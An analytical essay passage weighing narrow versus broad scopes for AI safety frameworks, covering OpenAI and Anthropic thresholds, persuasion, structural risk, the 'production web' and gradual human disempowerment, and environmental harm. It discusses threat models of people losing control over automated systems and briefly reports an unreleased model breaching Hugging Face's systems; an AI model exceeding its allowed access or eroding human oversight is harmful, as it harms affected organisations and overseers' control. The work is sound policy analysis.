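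The **net new** criterion gives the strongest reason to exclude climate damage. States have been able to make biological weapons for decades, but a novice who could do so would be a new danger. The world was warming long before 2021 and would keep warming if every AI company closed, because most of the warming has other causes that safeguards on AI can't remove.

Still, OpenAI does count additions to old dangers in other fields. Its "High" capability level is one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and one of its cybersecurity concerns is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. Such attacks can qualify as net new because the criterion includes outcomes that are new in scale. The criterion excludes emissions from AI on the assumption that they are a modest addition. If they grew large enough to change the scale of climate damage, they would be net new by the same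 reasoning, and the criterion should stop excluding them.

Climate damage is slow, but it can still meet OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because a harm has to meet only one half of it. Much of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and nobody can bring back an extinct species. Carbon removal might count as a remedy if it became feasible at a large enough scale. People can also prevent the damage by cutting emissions early, but that doesn't rule it out under this criterion, which is about whether harms can be remedied "once realized".

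Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, object to three of the five criteria because a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable. They are right, and OpenAI partly accepts the point, since it has a second list of capabilities for research that "could pose risks of severe harm" without meeting all the criteria. The criteria are a way of setting priorities. Their weakness in the climate case is that two of them exclude the harm because they cover only capabilities, and a third excludes it because of an assumption about quantity.

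### What a developer can change

The case for looking only at capabilities is stronger when it rests on what developers can control. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on people's choices, and that developers' safeguards and testing determine whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A developer can retrain a model, filter its answers, restrict who uses it or decline to release it, but it cannot test changes to the labour market in advance or reverse damage to the economy.

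*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), an Indian framework led from Ashoka University and unrelated to OpenAI's model of the same name, uses this kind of control to define a safety risk. It covers a risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. Biased lending decisions qualify because better training data might reduce the bias, and malicious deepfakes qualify because the developer could have built in stronger guardrails. Labour market disruption, digital addiction and the decline of people's mental skills do not qualify, because technical changes alone cannot solve them. Aggarwal and colleagues call these "some of the most existential threats posed by AI" but leave them out because the framework offers no way to fix them.

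ASTRA's list is quite different from OpenAI's. It includes biased lending, which is much less severe than mass death, and excludes the deliberate use of autonomous weapons in war, because the system is then doing what its designers intended. Limiting safeguards to severe harms and limiting them to harms a developer can fix are therefore separate proposals, although the narrow position usually combines them. Someone who wants both limits has to explain what should happen to harms that meet only one criterion.

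The rule is also hard to apply, because developers have partial control over both the harms it covers and those it excludes. A new version of a chatbot might well reduce digital addiction, for instance by encouraging people to take breaks, and a more efficient model would use less electricity for the same work. But no model update can remove the risk of a biological attack, which also depends on laboratories, suppliers and public health services. OpenAI acknowledges this, and its response to the most dangerous biological capabilities includes contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness. Developers have little control over the wider economy but a good deal over data centres, because they can choose sites and electricity suppliers and decide how much computing to use. The argument from control is therefore strong against testing a model for its effect on unemployment, but much weaker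 against a limit on emissions.

### Thresholds and the duty to stop

A short list allows a company to decide in advance what would make it stop developing a model. OpenAI's framework sets a "Critical" level in each of the three areas it tracks, meaning a capability that could open an unprecedented route to severe harm. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A comparable rule for a model's effect on democracy or employment would be difficult to write, because nobody could say which test result should halt the work.

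Events in 2026 provide some evidence that such a rule can work. In August, OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then paused two weeks of training to prepare models for release, kept its largest planned training run of a similar kind on hold, and suspended a significant number of other workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the assessment, stating that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

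The threshold was probably not the only reason for these measures. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI said it was not simply reacting to the breach. The plan also had a weakness. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, but according to Axios, it was still rewriting the document after concluding that Astra might have reached that level.

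Anthropic's experience is a more serious objection to the idea that short lists produce firm thresholds. When it explained version 3.0 of its policy, the company said preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. If it is this hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons, such thresholds differ only in degree from those for vaguer social harms. A limit on a data centre's annual emissions would be easier to check than either kind of threshold.

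The thresholds were still useful. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous content. But it has dropped its promise to reach an acceptable level of risk whatever its competitors do. Anthropic now recommends measures for the whole industry and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful company that stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace of development. OpenAI has a related clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival.

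A company may also stop without such a promise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It acted under a policy that relies less on preset levels than earlier versions did. A short list makes it possible to write a clear duty to stop, but competition and the judgement of a company's leaders still affect whether it stops.

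### Slow harm and the removal of persuasion

If people can correct a harm after it appears, they can wait for evidence and try different responses, but they could not do this with an engineered pandemic. Supporters of a narrow scope conclude that the most demanding precautions, which may hold back useful products on uncertain evidence, should be reserved for harms that people cannot correct afterward.

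OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how hard it is to sort harms in this way. The first version of its framework, from 2023, tracked models' ability to persuade people, and the company rated its o1 model a "Medium" risk in that area. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, including from the list of areas for research. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but it did not specify which criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that would replace the category: the Model Spec, which describes how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

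Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), concluded that OpenAI's only technical ground for leaving out persuasion was the criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz accepts that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, even imperfectly, that is a good reason to leave it out. But persuasion could stop people from dealing with the harm, because those whom a model had persuaded might no longer want to. Even a slow harm can be irreversible if it damages the judgement or the institutions that people would use to correct it. This objection applies to much more than persuasion, and OpenAI's criterion can accommodate it, since a harm that prevents its own remedy is arguably irremediable. Applying the criterion this way would require OpenAI to judge how a society would respond, which is much harder than testing a model.

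Experts were divided on the decision. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI or people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, found the change reasonable, saying that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. It can also be hard to say when persuasion is harmful. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

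The practical argument for the removal has since lost some force. As of May 2026, OpenAI (2026) covers harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Google also has a threshold for manipulation, although Google DeepMind (2025) explains its scope in much the same terms as OpenAI, saying that it addresses risks in proportion to their severity and reserves the most rigorous treatment for critical threats. Companies with similar principles can therefore still disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list.

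### Leaving other harms to other laws

Governments already regulate many of the harms missing from company frameworks. Environmental agencies issue permits for power stations and limit air pollution, some governments put a price on carbon, and labour law governs dismissals and working conditions. The environmental rules generally apply whether a power station supplies a data centre or a steelworks, which is an advantage because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. An AI safety team would know less about emissions than an environmental regulator and would have no authority over the rest of the economy.

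The companies divide their work in a similar way. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) puts the safety of frontier models under one heading and the workforce and energy under others. Anthropic says it wants to keep its scaling policy focused on its most central measures against catastrophic risk, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". This is a good reason to keep one document short, but it doesn't show that the risks left out are less important or that another document deals with them adequately.

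Existing law is also an awkward reason for leaving a harm out of safeguards, because the same reasoning would exclude biological weapons. Murder is a crime everywhere, and treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum treats established international laws and norms as a reason to include such risks, since they show that countries agree about them.

The argument is stronger when it focuses on gaps in existing rules. A ban on biological weapons lets a state punish an attacker, but it does little to help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release. A safety framework fills that gap. A pollution permit, by contrast, controls the source of the harm directly, so a framework would add little where regulators set strict limits and enforce them. It could add more where they don't, or where the harm comes from how thousands of firms use AI and no permit applies.

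Relying on other laws also assumes that governments will update them in time. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly" while the technology advanced rapidly. Legislatures might be no faster to adapt labour or environmental law. Supporters of a narrow scope can reply that governments should improve those laws, since a voluntary company policy is a poor substitute. That is probably true for carbon emissions, which many governments already know how to regulate, but it is less reassuring for economic changes that no law yet addresses.

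### Whether a short list binds anyone

Supporters of short lists also worry that a document covering every harm would not bind anyone. A company can't test every model thoroughly for dozens of harms before each release, and its tests would probably become superficial if it tried. A long list would also make it easier for managers to excuse a failure in one area by pointing to progress in another. NIST's framework, for example, covers harm to ecosystems but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

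Coggins and colleagues examined whether OpenAI's short list does better. They used affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to describe what an object lets people do. Applied to a policy, it separates actions the text allows from those it encourages, requests or demands. They then compared OpenAI's framework with the 24 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database compiled from earlier research.

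The framework requests evaluation in three of the 24 categories: cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and governance failures. It includes governance failures because OpenAI worries that self-improving AI could outpace oversight. Even in these three categories, it requests evaluation of only some risks, and leaves out lethal autonomous weapons, for example. In three more categories, it requests some research but no systematic evaluation. In the other 18, which include environmental harm, it allows evaluation but does not request it. Coggins and colleagues therefore count 21 of the 24 as deprioritised.

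That figure measures the breadth of the list, not how much danger it misses. The 21 categories are very unequal and include toxic content and the welfare of AI systems as well as the concentration of power. The study also covers only one of OpenAI's documents, and it reports that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and other problems outside the framework.

Their other main conclusion, that the framework does not require OpenAI to evaluate any risk, is more damaging to the narrow position. OpenAI's leadership can reject its internal safety group's advice or make decisions without the group, although a board committee oversees those decisions and the board can reverse them. If a short list is meant to make promises firm, this one had not done so by April 2025. Part of the researchers' reasoning is that the framework is only a PDF file, but that objection would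 apply equally to a voluntary document listing a hundred risks.

A list of known dangers also gives little protection against unknown ones. Mowshowitz argues that it is hopeless to defend only against threats that someone can describe in detail, especially when AI systems may come to know more than the people overseeing them. OpenAI's first framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate concern, whereas the second relies on adding new risks once they become known. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends that developers watch how people use their models, consult outside experts and check any new risk against the four features. This could work for dangers that build up visibly, but it is less convincing for the sudden and irreversible harms that are the main reason for having a short list.

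The length of a document may matter less than who can enforce it. Building codes cover fire, structure, wiring and drainage, and builders follow them because an inspector can refuse to approve the building. Company frameworks have usually had no such inspector, so companies have had to rely on clear, limited promises that outsiders can check. As laws start to require these frameworks, a regulator could enforce a longer list of harms if each harm had a standard precise enough to inspect against.

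## The case for covering indirect and cumulative catastrophes

People who want safeguards to cover indirect harm often fear the same outcomes, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control, as people who want safeguards to cover only a short list of direct threats. They think those outcomes could happen without any model directly causing them. Some see AI as one of several possible causes of a war or collapse. Others describe an automated economy that leaves people without food, water or political power.

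### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made an early version of this argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts then usually divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They wanted analysts to look at structure as well, meaning how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation affects the technology.

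Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War to illustrate how a technology can contribute to a catastrophe even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

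AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state having weapons that would survive a first strike. It might help a rival process enough data to locate missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A government that feared losing its weapons would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive. AI would have made nuclear war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. A safety test of the model would probably find nothing wrong, because the model would only be analysing data accurately.

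Competition can also make AI itself less safe. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched those brakes off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. This case is better evidence than the nuclear example because it happened, and it shows that even clearly direct harm can have structural causes.

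Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. If one engineer at Uber had refused to switch off the brakes, another might have done it. A rule requiring working brakes on every company's cars would have removed any advantage a team could gain by switching them off.

### What "directly caused" leaves out

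*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticised Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, which required a model to have "directly caused" the harm, for leaving out indirect and contributing causes and for considering only one model at a time. Several models might together do what none of them could do alone, for instance if an attacker combined models that had each passed their safety tests.

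Kasirzadeh gives several examples of contributing causes. Developing advanced models could set off an international arms race and make conflict more likely. AI's growing energy use could worsen climate change. Misinformation made with AI could slowly destroy trust in democratic institutions.

These examples don't all support the same change to a safety framework. An arms race depends on what models can do, and a developer contributes to it by deciding what to build and when to announce it. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research already covers something similar. Energy use is part of a developer's operational footprint, so a limit on it would have to be separate from any capability threshold.

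Anthropic's current definition avoids this criticism, but Meta's still requires a direct result. Kasirzadeh also warns that developers may evaluate each model in isolation and miss risks that compound across models, which could happen under any definition.

Designing a better test is harder than criticizing the old one, and a developer could accept all of these criticisms and still not know what to measure before its next release. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact and using statistical tools to trace long causal chains, but acknowledges the "enormous complexity" of predicting indirect effects far ahead.

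### AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, which suits contributing causes well. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, including through extinction or a collapse from which people could never recover. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

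Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can be a risk factor long before it matches human intelligence. If powerful countries see AI as a race, they may neglect safety precautions, invest in autonomous weapons and cooperate less on other dangers. AI-based surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens. Large technology companies can be hard for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in February 2021 that online platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

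Ord's list of existential risks includes runaway climate change and the loss of biodiversity. Rivalry over AI could make an environmental catastrophe more likely by making governments less willing to cooperate on the climate, even if AI itself produced no emissions.

The claim that AI is a risk factor is modest, and probably the easiest claim on the broad side of the debate to accept. It is less useful for setting priorities. Trade and border disputes can also make war between great powers more likely, and knowing that something is a risk factor does not tell us how large its effect is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also leave out AI's benefits and do not estimate its net effect. If AI worsened an arms race but made clean energy much cheaper, the total risk could go up or down.

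### From small disruptions to collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh makes a stronger claim: enough smaller harms could together amount to an existential catastrophe. Most writing on the subject has described a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly takes over the resources people need. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh cites, thinks of catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative kind, develops in stages:

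1. AI systems cause local disruptions, such as fraud, job losses or faults in automated services.
2. The disruptions spread through connected systems, much as the failure of one power station can overload others.
3. The harms reinforce one another, and society becomes less able to correct them. There may be partial recoveries, but the general trend is towards greater fragility.
4. A further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, triggers a collapse that people cannot reverse.

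Kasirzadeh illustrates the stages with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has weakened democracy. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

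The trigger in this story is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which most company frameworks already cover. Stopping the attack would prevent this version of the collapse, but a society that fragile might soon face another shock, such as a pandemic or a failed harvest, and no developer could prevent all of them. If AI does weaken society that much, protecting society's resilience makes more sense than guarding against each possible trigger. The thought experiment assumes that AI has this effect and doesn't try to prove it.

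Environmental damage plays almost no part in the 2040 story, although Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of small harms to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any past civilisation, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show that a local crisis can become global within weeks. However, the same connections helped scientists share data and companies distribute vaccines, and no general collapse followed. We can't tell from COVID-19 alone whether these connections would do more harm or good in a worse crisis.

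### The production web

The clearest argument that losing control of AI could kill people through environmental collapse is the story of the "production web", an automated economy that Critch first described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade in digital currencies that leave regulators without a paper trail. Courts can't find grounds to intervene, because competition law is based on whether consumers are worse off, and the companies' goods are plentiful and cheap. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then slowly run out.

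Critch and Russell's 2023 version adds climate damage and a fuller ending, in which people finally have to decide when and how to shut the companies down physically. At best, the shutdown brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst, people fight a war against the companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

In this scenario, loss of control and environmental damage are parts of the same catastrophe, because people can't stop the companies from using up what keeps people alive. This doesn't require any AI system to escape from a laboratory, build a weapon or set out to kill anyone. Even someone who cared only about human survival would therefore have a reason to watch what automated industry does to land, water and climate.

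Critch wrote several versions to show that the ending doesn't depend on the details. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand better records, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and the stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. Every version involves competition to produce more and faster. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which people, companies or machines carry out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to keep one member away.

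The variations show that many sequences of events could lead to the same outcome if competitive pressure is strong enough. Because every variation assumes pressure that strong, they can't show that it would arise.

Critch and Russell's analysis gives four premises, and the deadly ending depends on one more:

1. AI spreads while it benefits the people who use it.
2. Competition leads people to hand over control to AI systems, and leads automated companies to prefer one another as trading partners.
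3. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop.
4. Once the companies can supply one another, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect people.
5. The companies use up things that people need and machines do not, on a scale large enough to kill.

**AI spreads because it is useful.** This is the easiest premise to accept, since companies and consumers normally adopt technology that saves them money or effort. They may not see its wider harms until much later.

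**Competition leads to a handover of control.** In the Uber case, competitive pressure weakened a safeguard, so part of this premise has already happened on a small scale. A self-sufficient group of companies would be a much bigger step. It would need automated mines, construction firms, power supplies and freight, and robots that can build and repair the equipment. It would also have to manage without human customers. Even a heavily automated economy could still depend on selling things to people, and American consumers now account for about 70% of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

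**People fail to agree on a halt.** Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulation. They also describe a success in food regulation, which now prevents small amounts of lead in food from slowly damaging people's mental health, a harm no one would notice from a single meal. The Montreal Protocol also succeeded, but manufacturers could comply with it and still make refrigerators. An automated economy that supplied most of the world's goods would be much harder to replace, so a failure to agree on halting it is quite plausible.

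The most disputed premise is that **the companies have no reason to protect people**. The companies' owners also need air and water. If each company's AI systems did what its owners wanted, they would presumably warn the board about a coming shortage, or spend part of the company's huge output on preventing it. Even if production no longer depended on people, laws could also require companies to protect them.

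Defenders of the story can reply that the owners face the same competition. A board that stopped to review every major decision would lose business to one that let its systems act faster, so each board would give up a little more oversight. Every board might prefer a general slowdown but be unwilling to risk slowing down alone. The catastrophe would then result mainly from the companies' failure to agree on a slowdown, and better alignment of each system would help only partly. But defenders still have to explain why competition would be so intense that a company couldn't spare the small part of its output needed to keep people alive.

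**The damage is large enough to kill.** Neither version of the story includes an estimate of how fast the resources would run out. Farmland and fresh water are already scarce in many places, so a vastly larger industrial economy could plausibly deprive people of both. Oxygen is a less convincing example because the atmosphere contains so much of it. Climate damage seems more likely than suffocation, since a fairly small change in temperature or rainfall can ruin harvests. Water is also a doubtful example of something machines don't need, because factories and power stations use a great deal of it. The companies would therefore have a reason to conserve water, though not to share it.

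The five premises are much less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If someone gave each premise an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all five being true would be about 3%. These odds are only an illustration, and nobody has good estimates for any of the premises. But a person could find the story improbable and still want precautions against it, since few people would accept a 3% chance of human extinction.

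### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome without relying on the most disputed premise. In their account, people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner or user asked. They argue that the economy, culture and states serve people fairly well both because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. They think the second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever lived in a world where these systems didn't need people.

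Wages are an example. For more than a century, about 60% of America's GDP has gone to workers, who have used the money to buy what they want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. If AI could do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, most income would no longer go to workers unless governments redistributed it. The table shows how the argument applies to each system.

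| System | Why it needs people now | How AI could weaken that need | Extreme result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend | AI does the work and makes more of the decisions about investment | People cannot afford necessities |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their communities tend to die out | AI creates and spreads ideas faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones | Ideologies hostile to people survive without human followers |
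| States | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | AI produces the taxable wealth and does much of the policing and administration | The state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy system to correct the others can shift the burden onto that system. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

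The best historical evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Their governments need taxpayers less and can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway has large oil revenues and is a stable democracy, and some undemocratic oil states provide their citizens with a comfortable life. Depending less on citizens can make a government less responsive to them, but it doesn't usually lead the government to let them starve.

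Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs. Only the absolute kind would kill people on a large scale, and the step from one to the other is the weakest part of the argument, because an economy that rich could feed everyone at little cost. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it might not because of competition for land and energy, and add that AI-run surveillance and policing could stop protests before they had any effect.

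In the production web, Critch and Russell's companies destroy the farmland, whereas here the soil could remain fertile and still stop feeding people because someone else would pay more for the land. Environmental monitoring would give early warning of the first catastrophe but might miss the second.

### How speculative the chains are

Critics can fairly say that these arguments rest on stories. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that cumulative risk is too complex to predict by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because the real world is complex too. This response is incomplete, because a realistic picture helps a regulator only if it shows which changes matter, and Kasirzadeh leaves the monitoring and simulations that might show this to future research.

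Safety frameworks also cover direct harms that have never happened, but developers can already test whether a model can help with some steps toward a biological weapon. No comparable test exists for most steps in the production web scenario.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention another defence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that extinction would be so bad that even a slight reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. This is a reason to take unlikely dangers seriously, but it applies equally to every extinction scenario, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

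Smaller events that have already happened are more useful evidence. Critch and Russell describe the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. No one company was primarily responsible. The crash shows that automated systems can together do great damage that nobody intended, though in this case people stepped in afterwards and reversed it.

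### Whether people would correct course

The most detailed recent criticism concerns this ability to intervene. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. Jedlička says their scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and pass laws.

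Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Resistance to AI has already begun, with hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and a strike by American screenwriters who demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

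Institutions also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's protections for workers could soften the shock of job losses, while China's government could limit how companies use AI. If so, disempowerment would probably not spread evenly across the world, though Kulveit and colleagues tend to assume it would. People in one country could also learn from another's mistakes.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Kasirzadeh's account allows for partial recoveries and holds that society can correct itself at first but becomes less able to over time. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but argue that it would become less effective as states automated their police and armies. A stronger form of Jedlička's point is that both accounts start with people who can resist but include too little about what those people would do before they lost that ability.

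Resistance doesn't always correct the problem, either. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Differences between countries may not last if those with strict rules lose business to those without them, as in Critch's version with automated banks. Jedlička still expects that AI could divide societies into one bloc whose income depends on it and another that has lost work or autonomy because of it, and that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe disruption. Violent conflict between such groups would also be an indirect harm. His argument therefore casts more doubt on the smooth decline in these scenarios than on the need to prepare for social effects.

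Another reply is that AI itself would help people correct course. If everyone had a system that reliably served their interests, they could ask it where current policies were leading and which laws would prevent a bad outcome. If a large majority of voters understood the danger, they could probably get such laws passed. People could also share in the new wealth by owning stock in the companies or taxing them.

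This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power without noticing, but a less convincing reason to think they would keep it. Companies and governments deploy many of the most important AI systems, and a system that served its company faithfully might not warn the public about that company. People also ignore good advice. Most governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades, and emissions continued to rise. A warning helps most when the people who receive it can act alone. In the production web, the boards might understand the danger and still need an agreement with their competitors to act on it.

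### Who is best placed to act

Supporters of a short list say that governments, regulators and treaties should deal with dangers of this kind. Most people who worry about structural risk largely agree. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for shared norms and institutions because one actor's good behaviour may barely change the level of risk. They also say an international agreement would require a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them, and the political means to punish countries that cross them.

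Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs. Companies would report how they use computing power, as they already report on money and controlled substances. At least one institution would watch how automated systems interact across the world and judge whether people could still shut them down or redirect them. Kasirzadeh proposes that a central authority oversee the most advanced AI, while separate bodies monitor cumulative harm in each sector and share their data, much as financial regulators track risks that could spread between banks.

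None of this would fit into one company's safety framework. If a developer refused to sell management software because of the production web, its competitors would sell theirs and the danger would hardly change. The narrow position is therefore right that most structural risks are poor grounds for stopping the release of a single model.

But governments can't solve the problem alone if gradual disempowerment also weakens them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a financial interest in opposing some regulation, and that countries are competing to develop AI. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. A company that leaves the problem to other institutions may be relying on ones that don't exist yet or that its own industry is lobbying against.

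Developers also have information that any regulator would need. They can often see which industries use their models, how much the models do without human review, and how often the models interact with other AI systems. Kasirzadeh suggests that companies could add indirect causes to their safety frameworks, or that separate frameworks could cover them. Either option could require a developer to report changes in how its models are used without requiring it to halt its work. Reporting is much less of a burden than stopping, so it would be reasonable to require it on weaker evidence.

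## The case for a broader definition of harm that includes the environment

In most accounts of structural and cumulative risk, damage to farmland or the climate matters because people eventually go hungry or die. Three other arguments support broadening the definition of harm itself. Safety engineering, a much older field than AI safety, already counts environmental damage as harm. Two philosophers want AI safety to cover every kind of harm that AI causes. A researcher on AI and ecology argues that a definition centred on people delays the response to environmental damage. These arguments would add different things to AI safeguards, and their supporters disagree on some points.

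### What safety engineers already count

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is a guide from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, for people who draft safety standards for things like aircraft, power stations or household appliances. It defines harm to include "injury or damage to the health of people" and damage to "property or the environment". Under this definition, a spill that killed every fish in a river nobody uses would be a harm even if no person was hurt.

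The 1999 edition specified "physical injury", according to Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary. The 2014 edition dropped the word "physical". Electropedia also has a narrower definition from a different IEC guide, which covers damage to persons, property and livestock but does not mention the environment, so it probably excludes harm to wild animals.

Guide 51 applies to the whole life of a product, from design and production to disposal. For AI, this could include part of the operational footprint, such as pollution from making or disposing of chips. The scope of the assessment depends on what counts as the product. A data centre's exhaust fumes fall within it if the product includes the hardware that runs the model, but not if the product is the model alone.

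A broad definition of harm doesn't oblige engineers to prevent all of it. In Guide 51, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and safety means "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Whether a risk is tolerable depends on society's values, what is achievable and cost. Engineers first decide what counts as harm and then, separately, how much risk of it to accept. AI companies often make both decisions at once in their frameworks, by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths and assessing little else.

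Guide 51 also lets a standard cover only people, or only people and property. It therefore shows that AI safeguards could include the environment without departing from normal engineering practice, but it does not show that they must.

### Why some safety researchers would leave out systemic harm

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) accepts that safety includes physical harm to the environment. It describes this as a fairly recent addition, prompted by the climate crisis and best established in transport and energy. Safety assessments that consider environmental damage often consider harm to animals too.

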